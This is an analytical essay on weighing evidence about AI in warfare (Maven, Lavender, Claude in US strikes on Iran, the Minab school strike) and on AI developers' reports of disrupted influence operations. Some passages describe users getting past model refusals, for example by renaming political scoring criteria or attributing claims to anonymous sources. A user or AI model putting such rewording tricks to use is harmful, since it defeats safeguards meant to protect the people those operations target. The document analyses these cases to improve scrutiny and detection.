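This gives (200 / 10) × 0.5, or 10 a day. The air force then starts making 100 strikes a day. If AI has cut the preparation time to one hour, the formula gives (200 / 1) × 0.5, or 100. But looser rules could have the same effect. If analysts now need so little evidence that a file takes two hours, and the lawyers approve everything, the result is (200 / 2) × 1, which is also 100.

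A stored list of targets could also explain the rise. If the air force had prepared 900 targets before the war, it could add 90 strikes a day for ten days without anyone working faster. More aircraft would explain the rise if analysts had already been approving 100 targets a day and the air force could reach only 10 of them. Each explanation would lead to 100 strikes a day, so the number alone barely changes their relative odds. An investigator has to look for other changes that each explanation would cause.

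| Explanation | What else should change | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistance | Fewer staff hours per target; more targets found during the war | System logs, staffing records, operators' testimony |
| More aircraft | More flights, crews and munitions; a shrinking backlog of approved targets | Satellite images of airbases, flight data, supply records |
| Looser rules | Lower-ranking officers approve strikes; files contain less evidence | Orders, legal advice, testimony from lawyers |
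| Stored target list | Mostly fixed sites at first; the pace falls as the list runs out | Creation dates of target files, daily strike counts |

Suppose the air force is still making 100 strikes a day after a month. If the investigator thinks this has a 60% chance of happening with AI assistance and a 10% chance with a stored list alone, the likelihood ratio is 6 in favour of AI over the list. The ratio between AI and looser rules may still be close to 1, because both could sustain the pace. Staffing records and the target files would be better evidence for telling those two apart. The explanations can also all be partly true.

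CSIS cites US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war. This is better evidence of AI's effect than a strike count, because it compares the labour needed for similar output. But an exercise is easier than a war, and other technology had also improved in the two decades between them.

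The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. However, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials who said the military had compiled its target list over decades. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* also reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had promised "no stupid rules of engagement". Maven probably helped the military use the list quickly, but the figure of 1,000 does not show how much.

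### The rise in Somalia

The same problem arises with real data from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises Shabibi's article, gives counts from the monitoring group Airwars. Alleged US strikes rose from 64 in the two years before Maven to 153 in the two years after. The minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79, or from about 0.39 to 0.52 per strike.

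The US government had also loosened its rules. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, the general who then commanded US special forces in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof for choosing targets "changed dramatically".

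The two changes happened nine months apart, so monthly strike counts could help separate their effects. If strikes jumped in the spring of 2017, before Maven arrived, the new rules are the better explanation. A second jump in early 2018 would be more consistent with Maven. A country where the rules changed in the same way but the military did not use Maven would offer another comparison.

Neither test would show which strikes used AI. In *Maven's dawn*, the version he wrote for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) notes that the number of Maven-assisted strikes in Iraq and Syria remains classified. He rightly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the data do not show that AI increased it either.

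### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known testimony about AI targeting comes from Israel's war in Gaza. For *'Lavender'*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They said that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war. One officer, in a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), described spending about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was a man.

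The Conversation describes two other systems, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which identifies buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?", which alerts the military when a person marked by Lavender returns home.

The Israeli military has publicly acknowledged using the Gospel to produce targets quickly, but it disputes the account of Lavender. In a reply to the Guardian, it denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

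Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists, but disagree about what it does and how officers used it. The accounts of six people with direct experience are substantial evidence, especially if they agree on details that the six could not have learned from one another. The Guardian's coverage adds less evidence than it seems to, because +972 shared the officers' accounts with it (Fortune, 2024). The military's directives do not refute these accounts, since staff may ignore a directive under pressure.

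The army's own records could settle much of the dispute. Reviewing 37,000 names would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 37,000 hours at one hour each. Login times and the files reviewers opened would easily distinguish the two. To connect Lavender to one family's death, an investigator would also need the record of Lavender marking the person, the approval and the strike order.

The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A 20-second check of a person's sex would be strong evidence of a breach, but no court appears to have ruled on Lavender.

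### Microsoft's review of an Israeli unit

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft opened a review, and in September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the report and had disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Israel's Ministry of Defense.

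Microsoft examined its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, without opening the customer's files. These records showed how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, but they could not show whether the stored files contained phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its commitments to customers. Microsoft's findings complemented the sources' description of the content by confirming that the unit had the storage and tools.

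The New Arab reported that the review found the unit was using Microsoft's products to help carry out mass surveillance. Smith's message is more cautious. He wrote that Microsoft's terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians and that the company acted to ensure compliance, but he did not state outright that the unit broke those terms.

The review is also weak evidence about targeting. It did not examine whether anyone used the calls to choose whom to bomb, and an AI service listed on a bill could have been used to translate speech or do office work. Further evidence from Microsoft may be hard to get. The Guardian, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, cited intelligence sources who said Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

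### Claude in American operations

There is strong public evidence that the US military used a commercial language model in 2026. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude to classified networks, and CSIS states that Claude has powered Maven's language functions. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. News organisations also reported that the US military used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro.

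Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Neither statement describes what Claude did in a particular strike.

Claude's part in choosing targets is disputed. The Decoder wrote that Claude, within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One argues that Claude does not recommend targets directly but helps connect Maven's other models and simplifies the operator's work. Maven could generate targets before it included any language model, so it could have included Claude and helped strike 1,000 targets without Claude choosing them. A log showing the prompt, Claude's answer and the resulting entry in the target file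 would establish that Claude chose a target.

These reports do not show that the military broke Anthropic's terms. According to CSIS, the terms restricted use in fully autonomous lethal weapons and for mass domestic surveillance, and a system in which people approve each target is not fully autonomous. Hours before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, but gave them six months to do so.

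### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and other counts reached 175. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, shows that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. The images are good evidence that the military could have discovered its mistake, but they don't establish how the military made it.

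More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Central Command declined to tell reporters whether AI had played a role, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. The accounts that followed rely largely on unnamed officials:

- In March, Albergotti's sources blamed the people who had compiled the target list and missed the changes at the site.
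- The Los Angeles Times, cited by The Decoder, reported that investigators had found a missed note from an analyst and databases that did not share information.
- In September, Bloomberg reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found old intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the site.

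These accounts can all be true. An analyst may have entered the base in a database years ago, nobody may have corrected the entry, and Maven may then have recommended it to a reviewer who had little time. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI may amplify existing failures without creating the faulty intelligence. The edit history of the target file would show who first listed the site, and Maven's logs would show whether its recommendation affected the decision to strike.

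Headlines have gone further than the evidence. Erfan (2026) is titled *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, but its text lists AI as only one of several causes. The Pentagon had still not published the review's findings by late October 2026. The UN mission cited grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that finding concerns the attack on the school and does not depend on whether AI recommended it.

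### An Iranian targeting handbook and a failed test in Yemen

In one of two Anthropic cases that outsiders would have struggled to detect, an Iran-linked user had Claude help compile handbooks on US naval forces in the region from public information. The handbooks included recommendations for targeting those forces. Reading public websites leaves almost no trace that an outside investigator could find, but Anthropic could see the user assembling the material. It banned the account and shared its findings with government authorities.

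Anthropic does not report that anyone used the handbooks in an attack. To link the handbooks to an attack, an investigator could look for a copy among the attackers' files, then check whether the attackers repeated any of its mistakes. If a handbook gave the wrong location for a ship and the attackers fired at that location, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence, although the handbook and the attackers might both have taken the error from the same website. The user broke Anthropic's policy, but, as with the software that ranked targets in Taiwan, that does not show a breach of the law of armed conflict.

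The other case concerns weapons development rather than the choice of targets. A group in northern Yemen used Claude while working on guided weapons and test-fired a rocket. Within hours, its members returned to ask Claude why the test had failed. Their questions gave Anthropic evidence of a test it could not observe directly. Investigators have traditionally reconstructed such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. Fragments or satellite data from the same day could independently confirm the test.

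A successful test would have given the group less reason to come back, so this kind of evidence is likely to reveal failures more often than successes. Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. It banned the accounts for breaking its policy, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude, so any later tests may not appear in the company's records.

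## Using evidence from AI developers' records

Anthropic learned of a failed rocket test in Yemen because the people who fired the rocket came back to ask Claude what had gone wrong. Outsiders usually see evidence from such conversations only in a threat-intelligence report, a developer's published account of misuse that it found and stopped. How far to trust the account depends on what the records can prove and how the developer chose its cases.

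### From a flag to an investigation

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, leads come from detection tools, the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources. Investigators then review the activity, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts.

Detection tools include classifiers that score conversations for signs of misuse. People who run influence operations are so rare among a service's users that most flags are false. If 1,000 of 100 million users run such operations, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else, fewer than 1 in 100 flagged users are running one, so a flag is only a reason to look further.

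Grouping similar conversations can reveal a pattern that no single request shows. Anthropic described one such method, Clio, in 2024. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Staff see a description of a group only if the group includes enough different users. This protects privacy, but staff may miss a small operation because it involves too few users.

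Investigators also look for links between accounts, such as a shared phone number, payment card or instruction file. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news supporting the Awami League, a party out of power. Anthropic found that the person's program always requested 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Unrelated users would be unlikely to choose the same numbers unless they had downloaded the same program.

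A person then has to read the conversations and search for the output online. The first lead may reveal only a small part of the operation. OpenAI began its Burke Institute investigation with AI-generated social media posts and only later found the institute's collection of copied academic work.

### What the records contain and how they mislead

Prompts can give AI developers direct evidence of intent, which outsiders almost never have. The Bangladeshi operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". But a novelist or a researcher might write a similar sentence, and a prompt does not show what the user did next. In another case, users probably based in China had ChatGPT draft emails inviting American officials to paid consultations. OpenAI thought the users might be recruiting for an intelligence service, but acknowledged that some requests looked like ordinary recruitment. It could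 not determine whether anyone had sent the emails.

Users also paste in internal documents. During a campaign to defend an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina, a ChatGPT user in Pakistan uploaded orders that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Such orders are good evidence of coordination. Progress reports need more caution, because staff and contractors want to impress whoever pays them. The platform for manipulating Malaysian politics recorded millions of likes and views for one official's account, but Anthropic could not verify these figures, which came from the operator's own software.

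A document may also name a sponsor who never requested the work. Anthropic found a file that listed senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of work against the Muslim Brotherhood. The company linked that operation to UAE officials with high confidence, but a contractor hoping to win a government client could write a similar file. Some documents are forgeries. A Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic had Claude produce fake defence ministry communications from original design files. An investigator who found one of these fakes in another user's uploads might mistake it for proof that the ministry was involved.

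Connection data show where traffic enters the developer's network. OpenAI does not allow access from China or Russia, and people in Iran cannot normally reach Claude, so operators there use VPNs, and the data then show the VPN server's location instead of theirs. Investigators also consider language and working hours. The users who wrote to American officials claimed to work for a Hong Kong consultancy. OpenAI inferred that they were in mainland China because they were mostly active during business hours there and wrote in simplified Chinese characters, while Hong Kong typically uses traditional ones.

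This evidence is stronger against some alternatives than others. Suppose 85% of operators in mainland China would be active mainly during those hours, compared with 15% of operators in California. The likelihood ratio is then 0.85 / 0.15, or about 5.7, in favour of China over California. But Singapore and Malaysia share China's time zone, and many people there also use simplified characters, so neither clue is strong evidence against them. A night shift or an automated schedule could also make the hours misleading.

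The person named on an account may be a victim of the criminals using it. Anthropic describes criminals who used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Other criminals posed as resellers of cheap Claude access and collected their customers' login details. A developer should therefore check whether the account's usual user also sent the suspicious prompts.

### Fish Food: one prompt and seven tweets

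In the case OpenAI named "Fish Food", a user linked to the Russian media network Rybar generated seven tweets with a single prompt. Investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account.

Two people are very unlikely to write the same distinctive sentence independently, because the same thought can be worded in so many ways. An exact match is therefore strong evidence that both copies have a common source, though a match on a common phrase such as "Shameful decision!" would be almost no evidence. Investigators still have to check which copy came first, because the user might have pasted in text that was already online. If ChatGPT produced the tweet before it was posted, the published copy almost certainly came from that output.

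The pattern across accounts adds some evidence of coordination. If six unconnected people had each copied one of the seven tweets at random, the chance of their choosing six different ones would be

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2) / 7⁶ = 5,040 / 117,649 ≈ 4%

A better explanation for the pattern is that someone gave each account one tweet. This calculation assumes that OpenAI would have noticed any duplicates, and that the neat division of the tweets was not why it chose the example. On Telegram, four accounts posted texts from another generated batch, and two of them quoted the other two as if in conversation.

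None of this shows how the texts reached the accounts, because ChatGPT does not record what happens to text after the user copies it. The user may have controlled the accounts, sent the texts to colleagues, sold them to a client, or shared them in a private group. X and Telegram could compare the accounts' login records, and a seized phone might contain the message used to distribute the texts. The accounts also posted material that OpenAI's models had not generated, so the user was probably not their only source.

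Other prompts make a commercial arrangement plausible. The user asked ChatGPT to translate a list of services that Rybar could sell, including running X and Telegram accounts and supplying a network of amplifiers. The user also worked on proposals for interference campaigns in Africa, the most ambitious of which had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched these proposals, so they are evidence only of what Rybar hoped to sell.

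The six tweets also show how little a developer can infer about reach from a prompt. The most popular tweet had over 150,000 views, more than 2,600 times as many as the least popular, which had 57. The account that posted the most popular tweet had over 600,000 followers, while the account that posted the least popular had 827. Views per follower therefore differed by a factor of less than four (about 0.25 against 0.07). OpenAI reasonably concluded that the size of the account probably mattered more than the use of AI. However, six tweets are a small sample, and bots can inflate view counts.

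### A refused plan that went ahead

In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to work on a plan against Sanae Takaichi, and the model refused. The plan had six parts, including attacks on her position on immigration, accusations of far-right sympathies, and anger about American tariffs. The later status report covered all of them except a proposal to spread positive comments about Inner Mongolia, whose human rights situation Takaichi had criticised.

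OpenAI's investigators searched for a Japanese hashtag named in the report, meaning "right-wing symbiont", and found a small number of posts using it on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot from late October onwards. The posts carried memes about tariffs and Takaichi's alleged far-right links. One YouTube channel dating from 27 October later used both the original hashtag and a more natural Japanese version, which suggests that the operators had corrected it.

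The earlier plan set out the same themes about two weeks before OpenAI found the hashtag in use, which makes it less likely that the user simply noticed the hashtag online and took credit for someone else's campaign. The evidence supports the claim that a person linked to law enforcement asked ChatGPT for a plan, was refused, and later used it to edit a report on a campaign that other tools had probably helped to produce. It would be wrong to say that Chinese police used ChatGPT to write posts against Takaichi, because the posts did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

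The same user described many older operations. A match between a description and real activity is weaker evidence of inside knowledge if the activity was already public. One prompt mentioned a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that published dissidents' personal details, but OpenAI had exposed a site with that name in May 2024, so the user could have learned about it from public sources. Another prompt described creating fake accounts in dissidents' names on the social network Bluesky. Investigators found five accounts imitating one dissident, Hui Bo, all created on 5 December 2024. This match is better evidence of inside knowledge if nobody had already publicised those accounts.

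OpenAI could not check much of the rest, including a claim that 300 people in one province worked on such operations. The user also reported that operators had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident. Evidence of that would have to come from a witness or a record of the contact.

Some of the user's figures are more credible because they are unflattering. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (less than 0.3%) had received over 300 shares or comments. An employee has a reason to exaggerate success but little reason to invent such a poor result. The user also reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days, so the posts OpenAI found were probably only part of the campaign.

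### Tips from outside

Two of the nine influence cases in Anthropic's 2026 report began with tips. One tip came from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip led to a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing daily material for the radio station Lengo Songo. The user had Claude write scripts and also staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". Claude refused to name real people as militants, so the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

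Anthropic linked the user to Politology, formerly Wagner's influence branch and now reportedly under Russia's foreign intelligence service. All Eyes on Wagner (2026) gave its own account of the station, Lengo Songo, drawing on 1,400 pages of leaked Politology documents obtained by the newspaper The Continent. According to that account, the station published a photograph of a consultant for an American charity in May 2024 under a headline calling him an American spy.

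The leaked documents can connect the station to Politology, and Anthropic's records can show that someone used Claude to write for the station. Both are needed to argue that a Russian organisation used AI in its propaganda. INPACT supplied the tip and helped to confirm the identities, so the two sources are not fully independent evidence of who the user was, and a reader should not count them as two separate identifications.

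The Kenyan case began with a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender on its own service. It closely resembles the invented case of the sixty accounts. One user asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised Kenya's energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others attacked the opposition before the 2027 election.

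The user also ran the same template for retail brands under a marketing persona. This suggests the user was a commercial agency or freelancer, but does not identify the customer. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and did not know the user's real identity. It wrote that it had removed the "organization behind" the account, but this probably refers to a customer workspace, because elsewhere the company says it had not identified the organisation responsible.

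Tips from academics and platforms have also started investigations. Researchers at Clemson University provided the first lead for OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024), which describes a network posting partisan comments, and Meta provided the lead for No Bell. Tips help developers find operations that their own tools miss. But if a tip is wrong, several companies may publish findings based on the same mistake, so each should explain what it checked for itself.

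### What the companies disclose

The table compares the influence cases in OpenAI's February 2026 report with those in Anthropic's September report.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the case began | Identifies the lead in some cases | States whether each case began with a tip or internal work |
| Indicators | Examples of posts, websites and hashtags | Lists of domains and accounts, with some material available separately |
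| Numbers | Views and followers, but often only "a set" of banned accounts | Exact account or article counts in some cases |
| Confidence | Words such as "likely" and "very likely" | High confidence in some cases, no grade in others |
| Failures of safeguards | Refusals, and tasks the model completed | Refusals, and rewording that got around them |

Both companies report some embarrassing failures. When Claude objected to the political criteria for scoring the radio station's staff, the user gave the criteria neutral names and continued. ChatGPT refused to plan a Chinese operation but later polished the reports on such operations. However, these cases do not show how often safeguards fail, because the companies do not say how many similar requests the models refused or completed. They also do not say how many accounts investigators cleared after a false alarm.

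AI developers publish different kinds of evidence. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) sorts Gemini users by country and task, and attributes three quarters of the use by influence operators to Iran. That figure covers only the activity Google detected, so it partly depends on where the company looked. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described five state-linked hacking groups that had used OpenAI's models. Microsoft's review of the Israeli unit, by contrast, relied on business records.

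Meta's evidence is strongest on how material spreads, because it runs the platforms where people post. Its reports on networks of fake accounts have typically included counts of accounts and followers, and it has published lists of indicators for some networks. In May 2024, according to the broadcaster KQED, Meta reported finding AI-generated material in several operations and said this had not affected its ability to disrupt them. That finding predates current models and covers only operations that Meta caught.

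### Why the cases cannot show how common misuse is

Anthropic says that it publishes its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". A count of them would therefore reflect the company's choices more than the overall pattern of misuse. It would also miss operators who chose other providers or open models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that those operators may be more sophisticated.

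Selection can also distort a trend. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to classify the users' techniques, so the rise may partly reflect which accounts were selected.

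The odds that an account in the sample had at least a medium rating therefore rose from 0.50 (0.335 / 0.665) to 1.28 (0.561 / 0.439). Better detection could explain the whole increase if Anthropic had become about 2.5 times (1.28 / 0.50) better at finding and documenting higher-risk users relative to lower-risk ones. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also found more users asking for help inside networks they had already broken into, which is evidence that behaviour really changed. But better detection could also have made those users easier to find, so this finding is not independent of the rise in ratings.

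A developer could estimate how common misuse is by reviewing a random sample of accounts, including those its tools had not flagged. If misuse is rare, the sample would have to be very large. A type of operation that involves one user in 100,000 would probably not appear in a random sample of 10,000 accounts. Staff would also have to examine thousands of innocent people's conversations.

### Reporting on critics and competitors

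In June 2026, OpenAI described a group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who posed as ordinary Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity prices. OpenAI judged that they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. OpenAI depends on new data centres, so it had an interest in discrediting opposition to them.

The records provide evidence of deception. The users prompted ChatGPT in Chinese, asked for comments written as if by Americans, and discussed how to avoid detection by platforms. But many of their posts linked to genuine news stories about the cost of electricity. OpenAI acknowledged that the operation exploited existing public concerns, and found no evidence that its content had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026)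 said in its headline that the campaign had "achieved basically nothing". The case is not evidence that opposition to data centres in general is foreign or insincere.

Some related accounts claimed that ChatGPT user data had leaked. They reposted the Chinese network's material and once quoted a stranger's post within a few hours of other accounts in the network quoting it. Most had few followers, and X suspended them all. This evidence supports a finding of coordination, but it does not show whether a leak occurred. OpenAI said the claim was "entirely false," but because that statement concerns its own security, an independent security audit would be better evidence.

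OpenAI described its mission as building "democratic AI" and warned of "totalitarianism with AI characteristics". Readers can accept the evidence about fake accounts without accepting the company's view of AI policy.

Anthropic has a similar conflict when it reports on competitors. In September, it accused Chinese labs, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web. Chatbots tend to mistake the writing of Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude's, which is consistent with the accusation but does not show how Moonshot obtained its training data or whether it broke any rule. Account and payment records would be more direct evidence, but they are held by Anthropic, the accuser.

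### What outsiders have been able to check

Published indicators, such as domain names, let outsiders check part of a company's account against public records. But if the company publishes only the clearest matches, checking them will not show how often it wrongly linked other sites to the misuse. Checking a random sample from the full list would be a better test.

Outside research has changed at least one published assessment. In 2024, OpenAI exposed "Stop News", a Russian operation with websites aimed at Africa and the United Kingdom. It put the operation in Category Three of the Breakout Scale, largely because British websites appeared to have partnered with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign digital interference, and other researchers then found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add content without the site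 owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating to Category Two in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025).

This correction is a good sign, but it concerned websites that outsiders could examine. Nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected a misread prompt in the same way. ChatGPT had also written scripts and video prompts for the operation, but OpenAI admitted that it could not identify the other companies' tools that produced the videos. One video's French caption had a spelling mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. OpenAI inferred that someone had transcribed the caption from the audio, which it could do only by comparing its records with the published video.

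Low impact ratings are some evidence that companies are not exaggerating every threat. But a company may also benefit from a low rating, because it suggests that its product did little harm and its safeguards worked. Companies do sometimes give higher ratings. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI put the Russian operation Dark Clark in Category Five, the first operation it had disrupted at that level.

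### Privacy and access for auditors

The records that expose an operator also contain other people's medical questions, drafts and confidential work. Journalists who study propaganda may upload the same posts as the people who spread it, and an activist may use a VPN for safety. Publishing every suspicious conversation would expose these people. Even a redacted prompt can identify someone if it includes a quotation that a search engine can find.

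Developers can reduce the harm to users' privacy by limiting which staff can read conversations, recording each search, and deleting irrelevant material. They should also give banned users a way to appeal, since investigators can misunderstand a conversation. Deleting conversations sooner protects users but may destroy evidence needed to check an accusation months later. A developer could preserve the records for a specific investigation without keeping everyone's conversations longer.

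Social media companies offer a partial precedent for outside checks. Before Elon Musk bought Twitter, it regularly released collections of posts from state-linked fake accounts. Meta shared data with outside researchers before removing some networks, and later gave them access to an archive. Some researchers want AI developers to share more data. AI developers would need stricter controls, though, because prompts are usually private, while the posts in most of those cases were already public.

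An independent auditor could inspect records on the developer's premises and publish only the conclusions. The auditor should choose cases at random and include investigations that the company never published. If the records supported all 60 attributions in a random sample, probably fewer than 5% of all the company's attributions would be unsupported. The audit would not detect operations that the company missed or prove that the records were complete.

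A narrower option would let approved researchers submit a published text and learn whether the developer's model had generated it. For Fish Food, this check could have confirmed the exact matches without revealing the user's other conversations. The developer would have to refuse requests aimed at private individuals, because an employer or a government could use the same service to investigate critics.

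### Questions for readers of a developer's report

- **What did the company observe directly?** A prompt in its logs is stronger evidence than a user's claim about events elsewhere.
- **Which came first, the output or the post?** Without both times, a match may run in the wrong direction.
- **Did the model write the published content?** It may only have translated it, edited a report about it, or refused to help.
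- **Who supplied the lead?** If another organisation did, look for evidence that the company found independently.
- **Could the account belong to someone else?** Stolen keys, resellers and shared workspaces all weaken the link to a named customer.
- **Can an outsider check the indicators?** Archived posts and full domain names are more useful than cropped screenshots.
- **Does the company gain from the accusation?** Look for outside evidence on the points where its interests are strongest.
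- **What would the company have published if it had been wrong?** A record of corrections and rejected leads is better evidence of reliability than a long list of successes.

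## Naming the actor and stating confidence

A developer's records can link a published text to an account, but they rarely show who was ultimately responsible. The operator is the person who writes the prompts or runs the accounts. The employer is the organisation that pays the operator, and the sponsor is whoever commissioned or directed the work. In the invented case of the energy minister, these might be an employee of the public relations firm, the firm itself and the ministry.

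Each step in this chain adds doubt. Suppose the newspaper is 90% sure that the employee ran the sixty accounts. If he did, it is 80% sure that he was working for the firm and not privately, and if he was, it is 70% sure that the ministry was the client. The probability that all three claims are true is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, so a headline naming the ministry would be about as likely to be wrong as right.

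### Technical, behavioural and contextual evidence

In *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022), James Pamment and Victoria Smith sort the evidence into three types. Technical evidence includes traces such as IP addresses, domain registrations and payment cards. Behavioural evidence is how the operators work, including their hours, their templates and the way they spread content. Contextual evidence includes the message, its timing and the political interests it serves. Pamment and Smith also separate open sources from those that only a company or an intelligence service can see, and they call for a legal and ethical assessment before anyone publicly names an actor.

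Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan proposed an earlier framework for attributing hacks in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015). Analysts ask how the attack worked at the tactical level, what kind of attacker could have carried it out at the operational level, and who was responsible and why at the strategic level. Rid and Buchanan treat attribution as a matter of degree, not as either solved or unsolved.

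Each type of evidence suits some steps of the chain better than others. A shared payment card can show that one person ran two accounts, and a payroll record can identify that person's employer. Outsiders often have only contextual evidence about the sponsor, which is usually the weakest type because many people can want the same political outcome.

### Dark Clark

In October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which describes a Russian operation in Latin America that the company named "Dark Clark". The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation. It also ran the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on relations between India and Latin America.

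The centre employed real researchers. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 of the centre's articles, many containing original research. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that these employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. A reporter who asked one of them who the employer was might have received an honest but wrong answer.

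The employees' supposed boss, Mia Clark, was a fake persona. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) explains why OpenAI thought the ChatGPT users controlled the centre. The users' reports discussed wage scales and hiring and firing decisions that an outside observer would have no reason to make. But the same users took credit for events they had nothing to do with, and a dishonest manager could invent staff to inflate a budget. The centre's published research makes invented staff less likely, and bank records could settle the question.

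The users mostly wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, connected through VPNs and appeared to be in Russia. They addressed their reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify. These reports are good evidence that the users answered to someone, but they don't establish whether that person was, for example, an intelligence officer or a contractor's client.

Tests of published content would have missed most of this. Bot Mutiny notes that the users mainly had ChatGPT write internal reports, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. A detector that labelled the centre's articles as human writing would usually have been right. Some of the operation's fakes were released only as audio, including a recording in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government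 denied. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the case provided new information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

The sponsor remains uncertain. One candidate is Politology, the former Wagner influence network. The users asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation. They also claimed credit for activities that others had linked to Politology, including a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs. The users could have worked for Politology, or for a competitor that studied its work and boasted of its successes. OpenAI could not determine whether the same organisation was behind both.

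Attributing Dark Clark to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, would take a further inference. Lautman cites leaked documents, published by Forbidden Stories and its partners, which indicate that the SVR took over Politology. These documents implicate the SVR in Dark Clark only if they are accurate and Politology ran it. All Eyes on Wagner also found invoices showing that Politology paid for ChatGPT and Claude accounts, but did not connect those accounts to Dark Clark.

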